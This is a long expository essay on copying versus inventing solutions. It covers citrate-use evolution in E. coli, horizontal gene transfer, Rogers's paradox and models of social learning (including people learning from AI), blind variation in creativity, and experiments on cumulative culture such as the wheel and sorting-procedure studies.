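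The ability to use citrate was weak at first. Blount and colleagues inserted a single copy of the module (the promoter together with citT) into a cell from generation 32,000 that could not yet use citrate. Its descendants took more than 60 hours to start growing again after the glucose ran out, and then grew erratically. They had only a 1 per cent advantage over cells without the module. Later cells in the experiment carried up to nine copies and grew much better, and by about 33,000 generations the population had become several times larger.

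Strong growth also depends on a gene called dctA. The citT protein brings in citrate, which has six carbon atoms, and releases a smaller molecule in exchange, such as succinate, which has four. The dctA protein brings the succinate back into the cell.

### The same ability within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, tried to get citrate-using mutants faster. In some flasks citrate was the only food. In others the cells also had enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, then only citrate for the rest of the week before the researchers moved them to fresh medium. This produced 46 independent mutants. The first appeared after as few as 12 generations, and strong forms appeared within 100.

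Those 12 generations took almost three weeks because the cells barely divided for most of that time. The first weak form therefore took roughly 2,600 times fewer generations than in Lenski's experiment, but only about 250 times fewer days.

The sequenced mutants had evolved the ability to use citrate by similar steps. The region around citT had multiplied, and in the strong citrate users citT had come under the control of a new promoter. Cells from which the researchers had deleted citT never evolved the ability. Citrate use evolved quickly because the cells already had a gene for a working citrate carrier, and Van Hofwegen and colleagues stress that no gene acquired a new function.

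The researchers also copied the finished solution into ordinary cells that had never been exposed to citrate, from a common laboratory strain called K-12. They grew a virus on a mutant that used citrate well, so that some virus particles picked up pieces of its DNA, and then infected the K-12 cells with the virus. After four days in citrate medium, the culture was cloudy with bacteria, and the cells grew strongly on citrate as soon as they were isolated. Their DNA contained the mutant's new arrangement in front of citT.

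The donor's line had taken 43 days to begin using citrate, and longer to become good at it. Copying therefore took at most about 9 per cent as many days as invention, not counting the work of preparing the virus. It took less than 0.1 per cent as long as the roughly 4,700 days of growth in Lenski's experiment.

The copying may have involved a little invention as well. The recipient carried a second copy of a 140,000-letter stretch of DNA that includes dctA. A virus of this kind holds only about 100,000 letters, so the cells probably made the duplication themselves. Duplications are known to be common at that location, so this one may not have taken long to arise.

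### A solution that fits some strains better than others

The module worked much less well in other cells. Blount and colleagues put it on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a cell keeps in many copies. They inserted the plasmid into the ancestor of Lenski's populations and into cells from three branches of the population that later evolved citrate use. The ancestor and the cells from two of the branches were slow to start growing on citrate, and grew poorly and inconsistently. A cell from the third branch, where the ability had evolved, grew quickly and reliably.

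They had also tried and failed to insert a single copy into the ancestor's chromosome. That failure isn't very informative, because they looked for successful insertions by testing for growth on citrate, which one copy barely supports.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, got round the problem by linking the module to a gene for antibiotic resistance, so that they could pick out the cells that had taken it up. They inserted one copy into the ancestor and into cells from many points in the population's history, and let each strain compete against the same strain without the module. Each row below combines three strains on or near the line that led to citrate use:

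| Where the cells came from | Effect of the module on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early generations | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

In the middle period, activating citT would have made a cell less fit. Some strains from side branches fared far worse, losing over 20 per cent of their fitness. Leon and colleagues examined two of these strains and found that the module greatly delayed the start of growth. The researchers suspect that mutations which had improved growth on glucose had changed the cell's chemistry in ways that made the new carrier harmful.

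### Why the first route was slow

Lenski's group attributes the long wait partly to the need for earlier mutations. In previous experiments, they had restarted evolution from 270 clones frozen at different times. Only 13 clones produced citrate users, 17 mutants in all, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Different mutations had activated citT in these mutants, including duplications with different boundaries and insertions of mobile DNA. Blount and colleagues concluded that the earlier mutations had made cells better able to benefit from an active citT, but they could not rule out that some also made the rearrangement more likely.

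Leon and colleagues also point to competition. Early in the experiment, many mutations that improved growth on glucose gave a larger advantage than an active citT, so a cell with a slight advantage from citrate would soon have lost out to cells with one of those mutations. By generation 29,000 the large improvements had become rare, and a gain of 2.4 per cent was among the best still available. The weak citrate users could then survive long enough to improve. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, give a similar account, in which access to citrate became useful because the population had earlier adapted to acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose.

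Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, reject the appeal to history. They argue that cells with extra copies of citT arise often but do well only in the part of each day after the glucose runs out. When the next morning's transfer brings fresh glucose, the extra copies become a burden and the cells lose them. With weekly transfers, citrate is the only food left for days, so the extra copies can spread.

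Minnich and Hovde also think that Lenski's choice of strain slowed the evolution of citrate use. He used E. coli B, which has a defect in a gene called dcuS and so cannot switch on dctA when succinate is present. It needs an additional mutation to recover the succinate it loses. K-12 has no such defect, and they think all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use rapidly if Lenski had chosen it. Results from Van Hofwegen and colleagues support a difference between the strains. In low-citrate flasks with weekly transfers, 15 of 16 K-12 cultures produced citrate users within nine weeks, compared with 10 of 24 cultures of strain B, whose mutants grew only weakly.

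Leon and colleagues reply that starvation hides the effects of history. If cells without an active citT gene cannot divide, it hardly matters that the gene delays growth on glucose, and there are no cells that grow faster on glucose to compete with.

Minnich and Hovde support their case by estimating the chance of activating citT at about 1 in 10^5 and the chance of the extra mutation in strain B at about 1 in 10^9, or 1 in 10^14 for both. That matches their figure for the number of cells Lenski's experiment had produced by then. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the calculation treats the two changes as happening together in one cell. The weak citrate users were present by generation 31,500, and the dctA mutation came later. Once the weak users had begun to multiply, the second mutation could occur in many more cells.

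The defect in strain B cannot be the whole explanation either. All of Lenski's populations started with it, yet the same plasmid worked far better in one branch than in the ancestor, and a single copy of the module was harmful in some generations and helpful in others. So history did matter in Lenski's flasks. But Minnich and Hovde are right that a bacterium that already has citT can easily evolve the ability, provided selection favours the early steps strongly and for long enough. The time a population took to evolve a solution is a poor measure of how hard the solution is to evolve unless we also know what selection favoured in the meantime.

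### Genes from other lineages

Recombination lets one lineage copy a useful mutation from another instead of evolving it again. Animals and plants do this through sex. Bacteria reproduce by division, but they can acquire genes from one another by horizontal gene transfer, in which genes pass between organisms by means other than reproduction. A cell may receive DNA through direct contact with another cell, from a virus, or by picking up loose DNA from its surroundings.

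Genomes contain plenty of evidence of horizontal gene transfer, but they don't show how much each transfer helped at the time. Chu, Sprouffske and Wagner (2018) tested this directly in *Assessing the benefits of horizontal gene transfer by laboratory evolution*, using a nutrient called HPA. *E. coli* K-12 cannot grow on HPA, but strains B and W can, probably because they have a group of 11 neighbouring genes that K-12 lacks.

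The researchers grew 24 populations of K-12 for about 400 generations while gradually replacing their usual food with HPA. Six populations regularly received donor cells of strain B, six received strain W, six received other K-12 cells, and six received none. The donors passed on some DNA and then disappeared because they could not grow in the medium. Three populations died out, and the researchers excluded three more because of contamination.

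After 400 generations, all 18 remaining populations could survive on HPA, but the 11 with B or W donors grew much faster. Every clone the researchers sequenced from these 11 populations had acquired the 11-gene group. The researchers found no new mutations with a known connection to HPA in any population. The populations without a useful donor had evolved nothing nearly as good as the genes the others had copied.

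Chu and colleagues then tried butyric acid, on which neither the recipient nor any of the donors could grow, although the donors had some relevant genes. Over about 1,155 generations, 16 of the 24 populations adapted, most of them only after generation 800. The 12 populations with a different strain as donor grew no faster than the other 12, although some individual clones did. Only 2 of the 12 died out, compared with 6 of the others, but with so few populations the difference could easily be chance.

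### What a borrowed gene costs

A bacterium cannot choose which genes to take. In the HPA experiment, cells that needed 11 genes from strain B also acquired many others. Each clone had between 49 and 2,159 donor genes among the 3,893 the researchers could check. With strain W as the donor, the number ranged from 35 to 287 out of 5,387. Most of the extra genes were versions of ones K-12 already had, which probably limited the damage, since the strains are closely related.

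Genes from more distant donors are riskier. Chu and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers replaced genes in the bacterium Salmonella for parts of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. The replacements did the same job in their original hosts, which were other bacteria, yeast and archaea (a separate group of single-celled organisms). But the Salmonella cells grew poorly because they did not make the foreign proteins in suitable amounts. In another experiment, random pieces of DNA from other gut bacteria and from viruses also reduced Salmonella's fitness.

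The cells with foreign ribosome genes recovered within 40 to 250 generations, mostly by making extra copies of those genes. The transfer had supplied a working gene at once, but the population needed those generations of random mutation and selection to make it work in the new host.

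## When copying others pays and when it does not

Many animals can learn a behaviour, either by trying things out themselves (individual learning) or from others (social learning). Copying seems like the better option. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on the evolution of social learning, gives the example of wild mushrooms, where eating the same ones as a healthy neighbour is safer than testing them yourself.

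In 1988 the American anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that a population that can copy may do no better than one that can't.

### Rogers's paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps are individual learners, who always discover the behaviour that suits the current environment. They gain b from the behaviour but lose c in discovering it, for a net gain of b − c. The others are imitators, who copy a random member of the previous generation without this loss. If q is the chance that a copied behaviour still fits the environment, imitators gain bq on average.

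The value of q depends on how many others are copying. Suppose that the environment changes with probability u in each generation, that a change makes all older behaviour useless, and that a share p of the population imitates. A copy works only if the environment has stayed the same and the individual copied had the right behaviour. That individual was either an individual learner, who was certainly right, or an imitator, who was right with probability q. So

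q = (1 − u)(1 − p + pq), which gives q = (1 − u)(1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − u)).

With b = 10, c = 3 and u = 0.1, individual learners always earn 7, and the other payoffs are:

| Share of imitators | Chance that a copy works (q) | Imitator's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

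The first imitators do very well, because nearly everyone they copy has recently checked the environment. Natural selection therefore favours imitation, and imitators spread. As they spread, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. They stop spreading when bq = b − c, so q = 1 − c/b = 0.7, and the share of imitators is then

p = 1 − u(b − c)/((1 − u)c) = 0.74.

At that point everybody earns 7, the same as if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers's paradox. The population would be best off with slightly under half its members copying, but anyone learning individually could then gain by switching to imitation. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes social learners as "information scroungers", who get with little effort what others worked to find out.

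In this model, the effort of copying relative to inventing affects how many individuals copy, but not how well the population does. If copying uses up a tenth of the benefit, 61 per cent of the population imitates instead of 74 per cent, but everybody still earns 7. If the environment changes in more than 30 per cent of generations, even the first imitator earns less than 7, so nobody copies.

Rogers was answering a common argument that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, culture must on average improve survival and reproduction. The snerdwumps in his model are a counterexample. He concluded that the benefits of human culture must come from something his model leaves out, not that human culture is useless.

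### Ways out of the paradox

Individual learners in Rogers's model have fitness b − c whatever the others do. As long as some of them remain, selection brings everyone else's fitness to b − c too, so an improvement that helps only imitators makes them more common without raising average fitness.

For this reason, being choosy about whom to copy may not be enough. Ladas, Kavadias and Hutchison-Krupat (2023), in *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources*, report that the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that Rogers's result held even when imitators could choose whom to copy. Copying the successful helps the copier, but somebody still has to discover the new behaviour after each change. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, are more favourable to selective copying, and list it with switching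 between copying and individual learning among the mechanisms that limit harmful copying.

Switching does resolve the paradox. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed learners who copy first and learn individually only if the copy fails. Such a learner always ends up with the right behaviour and loses c only when the copy was out of date, so its payoff is b − (1 − q)c. If everybody learns this way, the whole previous generation was right, q is 0.9, and the average payoff is 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 9.7. The average is no longer held at 7, the payoff from individual learning alone, because nobody relies on that strategy any more.

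This assumes that learners can tell for free whether a copy works. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, works out what happens when checking has a price. With the numbers used above:

| Cost of checking a copy | What the population does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone checks | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | Everyone checks | 9.2 |
| 1 | 67% check, the rest copy without checking | 8.6 |
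| 2 | 28% check, the rest copy without checking | 7.1 |
| 2.1 or more | Nobody checks, 74% copy and 26% find out for themselves | 7.0 |

Once the cost of checking exceeds 0.7, scroungers reappear because some individuals do better by relying on the checks that others make. The population still gains from copying until the cost reaches 2.1.

Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, find a similar mixture of progress and free-riding. Each of their simulated agents looks for a single good option that moves from time to time, and chooses how often to copy and how often to search. In one example with ten agents, their formulas imply that self-interested agents copy in about 71 per cent of attempts and know the good option 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for agents who never copy. The group would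 do best, at 67 per cent, if everyone copied in only 48 per cent of attempts.

Learners can also improve what they copy. As Nakayama and colleagues summarise it, Boyd and Richerson argued in 1995 that Rogers's result is not a paradox if copying only saves learners the effort of finding out for themselves. They then analysed models in which copying also made individual learning easier or more accurate, and found that the population benefited. For example, suppose each person has time to solve only one wheel of the lock whose wheels click at the right digit. Nobody ever opens it without copying, but the fourth person does if each person starts from the previous one's settings.

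Ladas and colleagues propose a different solution, in which learners may not get the resources they need. When more individuals imitate, fewer compete for the resources set aside for individual learning, so individual learners succeed more often and the average rises. Part of this gain comes from comparing against a population without imitators, where the fixed share of resources that the model reserves for them goes to waste.

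How quickly copies go out of date also depends on what learners copy and remember. In the simulations of *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), learners who copied an expert's actions coped poorly with a changed environment unless they also built up a model of that environment. Old knowledge can also become useful again. *Memory, innovation and vertical learning* (Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler, 2025) simulated an environment that switches between two states, with individuals who can remember many behaviours. Children could inherit behaviours suited to a state they had never experienced. Learning from parents helped most when the environment changed at an intermediate rate, and it helped more when discoveries were hard to make.

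### Why the ability to imitate is rare

Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, observe that social learning is widespread in animals but mostly spreads behaviour that individuals could have learned alone. A young monkey that follows its mother around may come to eat the same foods because she leads it to places where they grow. Each monkey still learns from scratch, so improvements do not accumulate. Improvements can accumulate only if learners acquire new behaviours by watching others perform them. In 1996 most researchers thought that only humans, and perhaps chimpanzees and some birds, could do this. Capuchin monkeys, which are clever, sociable and good with tools, showed no sign of it in laboratory tests.

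Boyd and Richerson suggest that the ability is hard to evolve because it has little value while it is rare. In their model, individual learners acquire a skill worth b with probability d, at a cost c. An imitator observes n members of the previous generation and, if at least one has the skill, acquires it at a cost s. Otherwise it has to learn individually. Having the ability to imitate costs K, whether or not there is anything to copy. Imitation can spread from rarity if

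(1 − (1 − d)^n)(1 − u)[b(1 − d) + c − s] > K.

The first factor is the chance of finding a skilled individual when nearly everyone learns alone. The second is the chance that the skill is still useful. The square brackets contain the gain from copying the skill instead of trying to learn it alone.

This example again uses b = 10, c = 3 and u = 0.1, with free copying and one individual to observe. If only 1 per cent of individual learners acquire the skill, copying it is worth 12.9, but the individual observed rarely has it. The left side is then 0.12, so an ability to imitate that costs 1 cannot spread. Observing five individuals raises the left side only to 0.57. The same ability would be worth about 10.4 in a population where nine in ten already had the skill. If the skill is easier and half of individual learners acquire it, the left side is 3.6 and imitation can spread, but many would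 then have learned the skill without imitating.

This is the reverse of Rogers's model, in which copying is most beneficial when it is rare, because his individual learners always succeed and the first imitator has plenty to copy. Boyd and Richerson found the same barrier in a second model, where improvements can accumulate beyond what any individual could achieve. They also mention that imitation might have begun as a by-product of some other adaptation, such as complex vocal communication, in which case it would not have needed to provide a net benefit at the start.

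*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) also suggests that the benefit of copying depends on having competent neighbours. In its simulations, agents learn which mushrooms are edible from features such as colour and spots, and they differ in how many features they can take in at a time. Taylor-Davies put two newcomers into a population that learned alone, let only one of them use social information, and compared how long they lived. The copier's advantage was largest when everyone had a moderate capacity. With very little capacity, the others had learned almost nothing worth copying, and with a lot, the newcomer had little need to copy. In the simplest environments, low-capacity agents who let others' opinions shape their beliefs died sooner than agents who ignored those opinions. When Taylor-Davies let strategies evolve, selection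 favoured copying the most successful individual at lower capacities and following the majority at higher ones.

### Two tournaments

All these models compare a few strategies that their designers chose. The biologist Luke Rendell and colleagues instead ran a tournament that anyone could enter by submitting a strategy. They received 104 entries and published the results in 2010. Simulated agents could choose among 100 behaviours, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. In each round, an agent could discover a new behaviour by itself, observe another agent's, or use one it already knew. Only using a behaviour earned a payoff, so the main drawback of learning was the time it took. Successful agents had more offspring, who inherited their strategy but none of their knowledge.

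The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to older information. Copying worked well because agents tended to use the best behaviour they knew, so an agent that observed others got a behaviour they had already selected instead of the random one it would have got by searching alone. This made copying useful even where it took no less effort than searching.

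*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports a second tournament, which closed to entries in 2012 and had 51 entries and €25,000 in prize money. In some of its contests, agents had a fourth option: they could use a round to refine a behaviour they knew. Each refinement raised the payoff by less than the one before, and agents that copied the behaviour got the refined version. About ten refinements were enough to beat the best unrefined behaviour, but they took up a fifth of an agent's life, which was 50 rounds on average.

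The entries first competed in pairs, and the best then competed in larger contests. Entries scored higher if they spent less time learning and if they did more of their learning by copying. Refining a behaviour generally gave an entry no advantage, because the refiner did the work and others could copy the result, although everyone benefited from having refined behaviours around. Miu and colleagues call this the refinement paradox. The refiner's position closely resembles that of Rogers's individual learners.

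Even so, populations reached the highest possible level of refinement in 60 per cent of the simulations that allowed refining, because some entries had rules for judging when it was worthwhile. One entry refined only when its agents were old and had little future payoff to lose. The overall winner was farsightpolymorph, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, who had also written discountmachine. It refined while the behaviours around it were still crude and stopped once it estimated that they were good.

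A very simple strategy, copying once and then using that behaviour for life, did poorly in unrefined populations but could take over highly refined ones. When nearly every behaviour available to copy is good, checking and improving waste time. Miu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why people copy so uncritically. The simulations assumed that refining always works. They left out patents, which reward inventors, and the combining of several behaviours into a new one. These omissions probably make refinement look less rewarding than it is in modern economies.

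### People copy less than would pay

In laboratory experiments, people often copy too little. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2015) lists studies from Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden in which participants would have earned more by copying more.

Mesoudi and colleagues suspected this might be a Western habit. They asked 292 students to design a virtual arrowhead with the best height, width, thickness and shape, over three seasons of 30 hunts each. Before nearly every hunt, participants could see the scores of five earlier players and copy one player's design. In the first season, British men copied on about 14 per cent of hunts and men in mainland China on about 26 per cent, as estimated from a fitted model. Students in Hong Kong and Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain copied about as often as the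 British. In the second season, those who copied more scored higher in all four groups.

In the third season, the best design changed without warning. Theory predicts that people should copy less when the environment changes, but three of the groups copied more, and the mainland Chinese students copied about as much as before.

Participants in an online quiz were similarly reluctant to copy. According to *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 68 of the 225 participants never copied an answer, and only 19 copied on more than half the questions. Yet copying was associated with higher scores in the two conditions that gave participants information about others' success or prestige.

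One possible reason is that people learn from experience how far to trust others. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, tested this in six experiments with 1,941 participants. In one, some participants practised on a task where the majority usually chose the better option, and others on a task where the majority usually chose the worse one. When given two new options, 92 per cent of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30 per cent of the second group. Someone whose schooling rewarded independent work might similarly be reluctant to copy in an experiment, though the study did not test that.

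Whether under-copying is a mistake depends on who else is affected. In the arrowhead task, the five players whom participants could copy had already finished, so a participant who experimented alone helped nobody and usually lost money. In models such as Nakayama's, selfish agents copy more than is good for the group, so some reluctance to copy can be useful when a group learns together. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports mixed evidence on whether real groups explore too little.

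### Learning from AI

People can now copy answers from AI systems, which have learned largely from what people wrote. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added such a system to Rogers's model. In each round, the simulated people could learn for themselves, copy another person, or ask the AI, whose accuracy always matched the population's average in the previous round. Asking the AI carried no penalty. In the long run, the population was no better adapted than if everyone had learned alone.

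Withholding the AI whenever people could expect to do better alone greatly reduced their reliance on it but did not change how well they did on average. Letting people check the AI's answer, and work out their own if it was wrong, raised the average, though by less in a fast-changing world. The population also gained substantially if the AI could investigate the world itself with little effort and few errors. An AI that investigated often but badly left the population worse off, unless people checked its answers.

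Le's model leads to a more specific prediction. In it, each new AI model learns from a mixture of what people write and what the previous AI model wrote, and people ask the AI model whenever that gives them a greater net benefit than finding out for themselves. If finding out for themselves reduces the net benefit of a right answer by 30 per cent, the AI model's accuracy settles at 70 per cent. If it were more accurate, more people would stop finding out for themselves, and its successor would have less fresh information to learn from. More data or a better design would not change that figure. If copying loses information, some people have to keep finding things out even in a world that never changes. For example, if each round of copying loses 5 per cent of facts, about a tenth of the training text has to come from people who found out for themselves.

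The strict paradox depends on everyone having the same costs. When Le lets the cost of finding out range evenly from 0 to 60 per cent of the benefit, and the model writes 30 per cent of the text directly, accuracy settles at 81 per cent and the average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the model. The gains go to the people who would find it hardest to learn alone. Unequal costs seem more realistic, although Le has not tested the predictions on real users.

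Neither result accounts for people losing the ability to learn alone. Collins and colleagues tried a version in which each use of the AI cuts a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth, so that after ten uses it is about a third of what it was. Even with checking, the population did worse than it had without this effect. It recovered when people could also learn from one another, though with a larger penalty, because over time they came to prefer learning from other people, which did not weaken their own ability to learn.

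## How much of cultural evolution is blind

Rogers's model does not describe how individual learners discover a behaviour. Real inventors may try things more or less at random, or they may know roughly where to look. The better they know where to look, the less effort they need to invent a behaviour, and the less they save by copying one.

### Campbell's claim and Simonton's formula

*Without Miracles*, by Gary Cziko, quotes Campbell's claim that blind variation with selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Campbell also applied the idea to whole societies and called his theory "hard-line neo-Darwinian" for both biological and social evolution.

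The claim could be false, so it is not true by definition. *Without Miracles* argues that one can imagine worlds where people gain knowledge by prayer. Many philosophers have thought that people in this world absorb it through their senses.

Simonton's version, which concerns creativity, is more open to the charge. Simonton gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1, all from its creator's point of view. The first, p, is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, v, is how well the creator knew this in advance. Then

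creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), and sightedness = p × u × v.

| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use of a known formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unusual idea, informed hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| The same idea, no hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Fairly obvious idea, informed hunch | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Perfect lucky discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

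An idea is blind to the extent that v is low, so the formula for creativity already includes blindness as a factor. A creative idea must therefore be partly blind by definition, however people actually think. Simonton admits that the theory can now look like a tautology, but argues that it still leads to testable predictions. Oddly, the formula also implies that if two engineers have the same unusual idea, the one with good reason to expect it to work is half as creative as the one with no reason at all.

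One of Simonton's earlier predictions was easier to test. If creators cannot tell their good ideas from their bad ones, those who produce more work should have more successes but the same success rate. Several studies have challenged this "equal-odds rule". Simonton now thinks he distorted Campbell's theory by applying it to finished works, whereas Campbell had written about single thoughts.

### Where foresight comes from

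Many critics, including the psychologist Robert Sternberg, object that creative people direct their attempts. A chess player considers only a few of the legal moves, and an engineer designing a bridge does not try materials that obviously could not support it.

Campbell answered that foresight is another shortcut that earlier blind trials made possible. He was discussing the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic. Its designers, including Herbert Simon, had given it rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising proofs. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes his reply that such selectivity, where it is appropriate, "represents already achieved wisdom of a more general sort".

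This may well be true of the origin of foresight, but we can't use it to estimate how many trials the next invention will take. Suppose a locksmith has learned from many jobs that half of all owners use one of 100 likely birth years as their code. If she tries those first, she opens half the locks within 100 tries and averages about 2,550 tries per lock, compared with about 5,000 for a locksmith without this knowledge. By Campbell's reasoning her knowledge rests on blind trials, since she once had to open locks without it, but she doesn't have to repeat those trials for each new lock.

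The reply is also hard to test, because its defenders can attribute any successful foresight to earlier selection that nobody observed. Experiments can address narrower questions, such as whether people try useful changes more often than useless ones, and whether people can improve a technology without understanding it.

### A wheel that improved

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment in which 140 participants in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre track. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 12^4 = 20,736 different wheels. Weights close to the axle make a wheel easier to spin. Moving the top and right-hand weights outwards gives it a better start but makes it harder to spin, so the best design is a compromise.

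The participants formed 28 chains of five. Each participant had five trials and, except for the first in the chain, could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. In half the chains, participants also wrote a short theory for the next person.

In the chains without theories, the average speed on a participant's last trial rose from 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth. That cut the run from about 29 seconds to 25, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. Afterwards, participants judged which wheel was faster in each of ten pairs. The first generation averaged 4.6 right answers and the fifth 4.5, so their understanding had apparently not improved along with the wheel.

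Written theories made no clear difference to speed. Of the 56 participants who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, and 18 received one that covered neither. Those whose theory covered one principle understood it better than people without a theory, but understood the other worse. They had mostly built wheels of the kind their theory recommended, so they saw little of what else could affect speed.

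The Lille group concluded that a technology can improve through small changes that people keep without knowing why they work. This is a weaker claim than that the changes were blind. Participants tended to place the wheel's centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, where it helps, and the researchers accept that such intuitions sped up the improvement. The task was also fairly easy, since each chain made 25 trials and 25 randomly chosen wheels would on average include one from the best 4 per cent.

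### Did the participants understand it after all?

The sharpest criticism concerns the test, which let participants answer "no difference" for each pair of wheels, although that was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* suggests that participants may have assumed each of the three answers was right about equally often. They would then have lost about a third of the marks for a reason unrelated to understanding. Someone who knew only that the two wheels always differed could have scored 5 by guessing, more than the participants did.

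The Lyon group repeated the experiment in 2020 with longer tests that left out this option, and understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports the same result from a later experiment in which participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Scores on the comparison test rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. However, the theories participants wrote, scored from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was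 flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

The better theories don't prove understanding either. Each participant after the first had read the previous person's theory and could have copied the good parts. Speed and the quality of theories both rose over the generations, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Participants in all three cities also had a formal education, and most had probably encountered some of the relevant physics at school.

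The later experiments undermine the claim that understanding did not increase, but they do not show that understanding was necessary to improve the wheel. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, add that the Lyon group's account leaves out the time and energy people would need to acquire skills without learning from others. Someone who could work out a good wheel alone might still save effort by starting from someone else's.

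### Procedures that few people find alone

A method of solving a problem is harder to copy than a wheel, because the learner can see the wheel but has to infer the method from what somebody does. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), tested whether such methods survive copying. Their 3,450 participants each had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons.

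The experiment had 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. The first generation worked alone, and each first generation was shared by two populations. In one, later participants could see how well members of the previous generation had done before choosing whom to learn from, while in the other they chose without this information.

Two procedures accounted for 80 per cent of those that the researchers could identify. Selection sort compares the first position with each later one, then the second with each later one, and so on. It always makes 15 comparisons, one for each pair of positions. Gnome sort compares neighbours. When two images swap, the participant follows the moved image back until it stops swapping, then returns to where the backward moves began. This takes five comparisons if the images are already in order and about 11 on average if the order is random.

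Only 20 of the 150 people who worked alone used gnome sort, about two in each first generation. What happened next depended on whether people could see who was doing well:

| | Learners could see performance | Learners could not |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure that came to dominate | Gnome sort, in 8 of 10 populations | Selection sort, in 9 of 10 populations |
| Average score in generations 9 to 12 (maximum 1) | 0.51 | 0.43 |

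People who worked alone averaged 0.33. In a follow-up, others practised alone for 52 trials, the same number that four generations had in total. They did better than the people who copied without seeing performance but worse than those who could see it. People can therefore learn more from long practice than from a demonstrator chosen at random, although practice takes four times as many trials.

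Copying gnome sort often failed. About 65 per cent of participants who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves. The procedure survived because successful users attracted enough learners to make up for these failures. Demonstrations did more to pass it on than written descriptions.

This is good evidence for selective retention, but the variation was hardly blind. People reasoned about the problem, and some found complete, working procedures within a few trials. Their biases did not favour the best method. Selection sort seems to come to mind easily and is easy to explain, so without information about performance it displaced a better procedure.

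### Tweaks and leaps

Laboratory tasks are small, and their designers know the best answer. Between 1998 and 2012, the software company MathWorks ran programming contests with much harder problems. In each contest, participants had a week to write code for a problem with no practical exact solution. They could submit as many entries as they liked, and for most of the week they could see each other's scores and read and reuse each other's code. Prizes were small, such as a T-shirt, so people competed mainly for reputation.

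*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 48,000 entries from 19 contests. On average, the best solution scored 40 times better than the first. Participants copied heavily, and half of all entries were more than 90 per cent similar to the leading entry at the time. Fewer than 4 per cent consisted mostly of new lines of code.

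The researchers distinguished tweaks, which changed the leading entry slightly, from leaps, which differed from it greatly. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by between two and three to one among all entries, and by 16 to one among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was roughly five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But successful leaps improved the score by about 11 times as much, on average, as successful tweaks.

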